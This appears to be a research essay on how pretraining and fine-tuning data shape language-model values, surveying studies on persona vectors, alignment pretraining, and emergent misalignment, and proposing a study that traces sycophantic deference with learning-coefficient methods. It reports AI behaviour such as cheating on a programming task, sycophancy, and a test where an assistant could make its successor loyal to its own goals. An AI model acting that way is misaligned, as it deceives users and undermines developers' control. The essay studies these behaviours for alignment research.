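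They fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. When they trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts were in line with the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

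Preference optimisation on two standard datasets mostly changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ in style but express similar values. To test this explanation, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and labelled the supporting one as preferred. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common algorithm, raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, while training with PPO, an older algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model, did not change it.

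The study's conclusion that preference optimisation rarely changes values is a little too strong for its results. A third algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27 using a standard dataset, more than Alpaca had added on immigration. It is also unclear how much the study shows about values, because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. The model may have learned that way of answering rather than a view about immigration.

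Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in commercial models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones, cheated on a programming task and chose wrongly in alignment dilemmas about as often as the production versions did. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because every model had undergone both.

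### What pretraining contributes

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal signals that corresponds to a trait. One trait was sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. The researchers had the model continue text about a sycophantic character and text about an opposite one, and used the difference between the average signals as the vector. Adding this vector to the model's signals should make its answers more sycophantic.

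They found vectors that worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chatbot. But the timing differed by trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end. The directions also kept changing. Their cosine similarity with the final vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) began at about 0.3 and rose steadily.

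A persona vector in a base model is better evidence of a capability than of a value. A model trained on many novels can portray a flatterer or an honest critic, and the vector doesn't show which one the model will resemble when it isn't asked to play a character. The same caution applies to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports separate directions for five kinds of moral concern in all seven base models tested.

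In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how pretraining affects what a model does by default. They wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offer it an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the assistant can make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. For 2,671 of these questions, they generated documents about AI systems in similar situations. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, whose pretraining data differed only in its content about AI. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

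| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the data. All four models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

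This is strong evidence that pretraining data affect the answers, although the cost limited Tice and colleagues to one training run per condition. The questions are also much simpler than real situations, since the model only chooses between two described actions.

Their results on timing are harder to interpret. They gave one model about 500 million tokens of documents on aligned AI in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A model that had received about ten times as many such tokens throughout training did so 13.2% of the time. Models can therefore end up behaving in nearly the same way even if they acquired that behaviour at very different times, so researchers can't date a value by testing only the finished model.

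*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that values instilled from the beginning may persist more strongly than values added at the end. The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% gives this hypothesis little support. More post-training might reveal a larger difference.

An effect can also reverse between stages. Documents about misaligned AI made the base model somewhat worse, but after post-training that model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Influence scores from the base model might have had the wrong sign for the finished chatbot, as early scores would have for the network that learned to tell animals apart.

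### Which examples matter

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked such examples by approximate influence functions and retrained models on selected ones. High-scoring examples produced more misalignment than low-scoring ones. Selecting examples by ratings of how wrong and assertive they were worked less well. The most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for their influence.

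*Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that removing small, influential subsets of the data predictably reduced misalignment. These results are more encouraging than those of Luo and colleagues, whose influence scores failed to predict how reweighting would affect refusals. Any new method therefore has to outperform an existing one that sometimes works.

Removing every example that shows the unwanted trait is an obvious alternative that often works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*. The team analysed traits in Gemini that included negative emotion and confusion about the date. Evidently, data that don't display a trait can also help sustain it, so a method that finds less obvious causes could be useful.

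Training on one value can also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects for 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained separate copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time, using either DPO with 4,000 preference pairs per value or supervised fine-tuning on answers to about 5,000 synthetic prompts.

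They then tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the original model's score on some value and a′ is the score after training on another, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.55 gives 0.25, meaning training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25. For each model and training method, Liu and colleagues compared results for 49 training values and all 66 tested values, producing a 49-by-66 table of effects.

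Before training, they tried to predict this table from the similarity between values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effects. The best methods based on the model's internal signals reached 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The geometric tools could beat 0.45, and they would need to do so to be worth using.

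### Separating deference from its rivals

Deference to the user at the expense of accuracy would suit a first geometric study because factual questions have known answers and the work on persona vectors provides a comparison. OLMo-3-7B is a natural choice of model because its pretraining checkpoints are public. The results from post-training suggest saving many more checkpoints early in supervised fine-tuning.

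The study would begin with a contrast set, a collection of prompts on which deference and similar traits lead to different answers. A model that answers wrongly may not know the answer, so the study should use only questions the model gets right when nobody offers an opinion. The model may also answer wrongly because it repeats any answer that appears in the prompt, or because it treats the user as a well-informed source. Four versions of one question, such as which city is the capital of Australia, are enough to separate these possibilities.

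| What the user says | Values accuracy | Defers to the user | Repeats the prompt | Treats the user as a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| "I'm certain it's Sydney" | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| "A friend says Sydney, but I doubt it" | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| "I have no idea, but I'd love it to be Sydney" | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

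Each column has a different pattern. A real contrast set would need many questions and other settings, such as reviewing a user's code or judging a user's essay. A tendency that appears only in geography questions is hardly a value. Training on one value changes others, so the study should also test neighbouring traits, such as politeness and willingness to follow instructions.

The researchers should use half of the contrast set to choose data and keep the other half for the final test. The reward-model experiment used the same questions for both purposes, which made its gains harder to judge.

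### Following the trait through training

At every checkpoint, the researchers would measure how often the model defers and estimate a data-refined LLC on the contrast set. The ordinary estimate often turns negative on narrow data, but measuring changes in the model's predictions, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B, avoids this. The researchers would also have to show that the sampled weights preserve the model's predictions.

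A study would need to estimate two local learning coefficient (LLC) curves, one for prompts in which the user gives a wrong opinion and one for the same questions without an opinion. If both curves turn at the same time, the model is probably learning about the facts or about answering questions in general. A turn in only the first curve would suggest a change in how the model uses the opinion.

Researchers have to fix the rule for identifying a turning point before anyone sees the curves. If the trait forms gradually, a single date would be misleading, so they could instead report the interval in which deference goes from 10% to 90% of its total change.

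A further experiment would test whether the LLC can detect a difference that does not show in a model's behaviour on its training data. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of a model on conversations in which the user's opinion is always correct, so that deference and accuracy lead to the same answers, as the two bracket rules did. If some copies turned out deferential on the contrast set and others accurate, researchers could check whether LLC estimates made only on the training conversations differ between the two groups.

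### Predicting the data and retraining

To trace the data, the researchers need an observable that represents deference. A simple choice is

φ(w) = (loss on the accurate answer) − (loss on the deferential answer),

averaged over prompts in which the two differ. It is high when the model finds the deferential answer more likely. If a training example's susceptibility for this observable is positive, giving the example more weight should make the model more deferential.

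The researchers would calculate the susceptibilities before, during and after the main change in behaviour, because an example's influence can change sign. They would then publish a list of the examples that they expect to matter at each point, return to the checkpoint before the change, and retrain under these conditions:

| Change to the data | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| None | How much deference varies between ordinary runs |
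| Remove the examples with the highest susceptibilities | Whether the prediction is right |
| Duplicate those examples | Whether the opposite change has the opposite effect |
| Remove random examples with similar sources, lengths and losses | Whether removing any similar data would do the same |
| Remove examples that a language model labels as deferential | Whether the obvious choice works as well |
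| Remove the examples chosen by gradient similarity | Whether a cheaper calculation works as well |

Because of duplication, other data may make up for the examples the researchers remove, so removal could have little effect even if those examples had contributed to the trait. The researchers could also test the prediction about timing by making the same change later in training and checking whether its effect differs as predicted.

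Researchers should test the method on a trait whose origin is known before trying it on one whose origin is unknown. The models that Tice and colleagues released suit this test because the documents added to their training data are known to have changed the models' choices. If the method works, susceptibilities should rank those documents far above ordinary text.

Another option is to plant the trait. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on about 20 examples. A study could mix such examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and check whether the method finds them. Success would be only weak evidence, because planted traits may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that simple comparisons of internal signals before and after narrow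 fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

### What would count as failure

The attempt to date the trait would fail if the LLC curve for prompts with an opinion turned no earlier than the model's behaviour or the persona vector and showed no change that those two measures didn't. It would also fail if the turning point moved substantially when the sampler settings changed or appeared in only a minority of the runs.

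Tracing the data would fail if removing the examples selected using susceptibilities changed deference no more than removing the matched random ones. If removing them had a larger effect than removing the random examples, but no larger than removing the labelled examples or those chosen by gradient similarity, the susceptibilities would be informative but not worth the extra effort.

These comparisons need repeated runs. Suppose the deference rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. With five runs per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 4 points. The six conditions in the table would then require 30 runs, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. One of the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours,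 so 30 would take about 600,000.

### The cost of the measurements

Suppose the researchers draw 1,000 weight settings at each of 20 checkpoints and compute the loss on 100,000 training examples for every draw. This takes

1,000 × 100,000 × 20 = 2 billion

forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one example. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight and token. For a model with seven billion weights and examples of 500 tokens, the total is about 1.4 × 10²² operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 9,700 hours, roughly half as long as one of the pretraining runs above. A model with one billion weights would need about 1,400 hours.

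These figures are for draws in which all the weights vary. To learn which component responds, the researchers would need separate draws for each one. Pythia-1B has 144 components, so this would take 144 times as much computation. They could save much more computation by calculating susceptibilities only before, during and after the change. Three checkpoints take 300 million passes, and the LLC estimates at the other checkpoints need only the much smaller contrast set.

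Even 1,000 draws may be too few to identify single examples. If the draws were independent, the estimated correlation between φ and the loss on an unrelated example would typically be off by about 0.03. Among 100,000 unrelated examples, the largest correlation would be about 0.14 by chance, so an example with a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to pick out. The errors would be larger with SGLD draws, which are less informative than independent ones. The researchers could repeat the calculation with separate chains and keep only the examples that rank highly each time. They could also compare groups of examples, such as all the conversations from one source.

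### Do these tools suit values?

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with two founders of Timaeus, Jesse Hoogland says he thinks the tools could help because the shape of the loss landscape may distinguish two models that behave identically in training, and because researchers can connect model components to patterns in the data without first working out the full mechanism. He hopes the relation between data and trained model is partly invertible, so that developers could choose data that make models more reliably aligned.

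The evidence for these points is uneven. The induction circuit stood out in the susceptibilities, but the researchers already knew about it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) tracked the gridworld agent's change of goal only noisily, and reweighting the reward model's data had unpredicted side effects.

Daniel Murfet, the other founder in the interview, hopes to trace the structures behind a worrying behaviour to a pattern in the data and then intervene earlier in training. He calls this ambitious for complex behaviour. He also doubts that developers could get far by finding good examples and adding them partway through training, which he considers too imprecise. Tice and colleagues did something close to this when they added documents about aligned AI late in training, and it greatly reduced misaligned choices. They measured the effect with simple questions, so their results don't show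 whether the method would also remove a complex mechanism, which is the case Murfet has in mind.

Researchers must name a value before they can choose an observable for it, which is a serious difficulty. Building the contrast set for deference, for example, requires knowing what deference looks like and which traits resemble it. Persona vectors and influence functions have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer them, but it makes susceptibilities less promising for discovering a value that nobody suspected. An LLC curve for the full training mix can be estimated without naming a value, but a turn in that curve would not identify the value.

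Values may also form too gradually to date. The persona vectors changed direction throughout pretraining, and each trait developed at its own pace. Murfet says that nobody expects hundreds of clear steps in the training curves of large models, and that researchers will need more finely tuned measurements to find structure in a process that looks uniform. Gradual formation would make the first half of the proposed study less informative, but it would matter less for the second half, because a susceptibility can be calculated at any checkpoint, even when no transition is under way.

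When a value is spread across many components, the main difficulty is locating it. A search through single components could miss it, just as such a search would have missed the joint effect of the first-layer heads in Pythia-1B. Susceptibilities calculated with all the weights varying could still show which data affect the value.

The easiest doubt to test is whether simpler methods would work as well. Ji and colleagues argue that the only way to find out whether singular learning theory adds anything to curvature is to compute both. The same applies to comparisons with persona vectors and gradients. Hoogland says in the interview that Timaeus was trying to show that its tools offer something beyond existing techniques. The table of effects from Liu and colleagues would allow a direct comparison.

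Researchers could take 100 examples for each of the 66 values, draw 1,000 weight settings around the untrained base model's checkpoint, and calculate the covariance between the losses for each pair of values. That would take 6.6 million forward passes per model, about 300 times fewer than the full study, and no new training. Covariances are symmetric, so they could not predict cases where training on honesty affects kindness more than the reverse. The similarity measures that reached 0.45 have the same limitation, so the comparison is fair.
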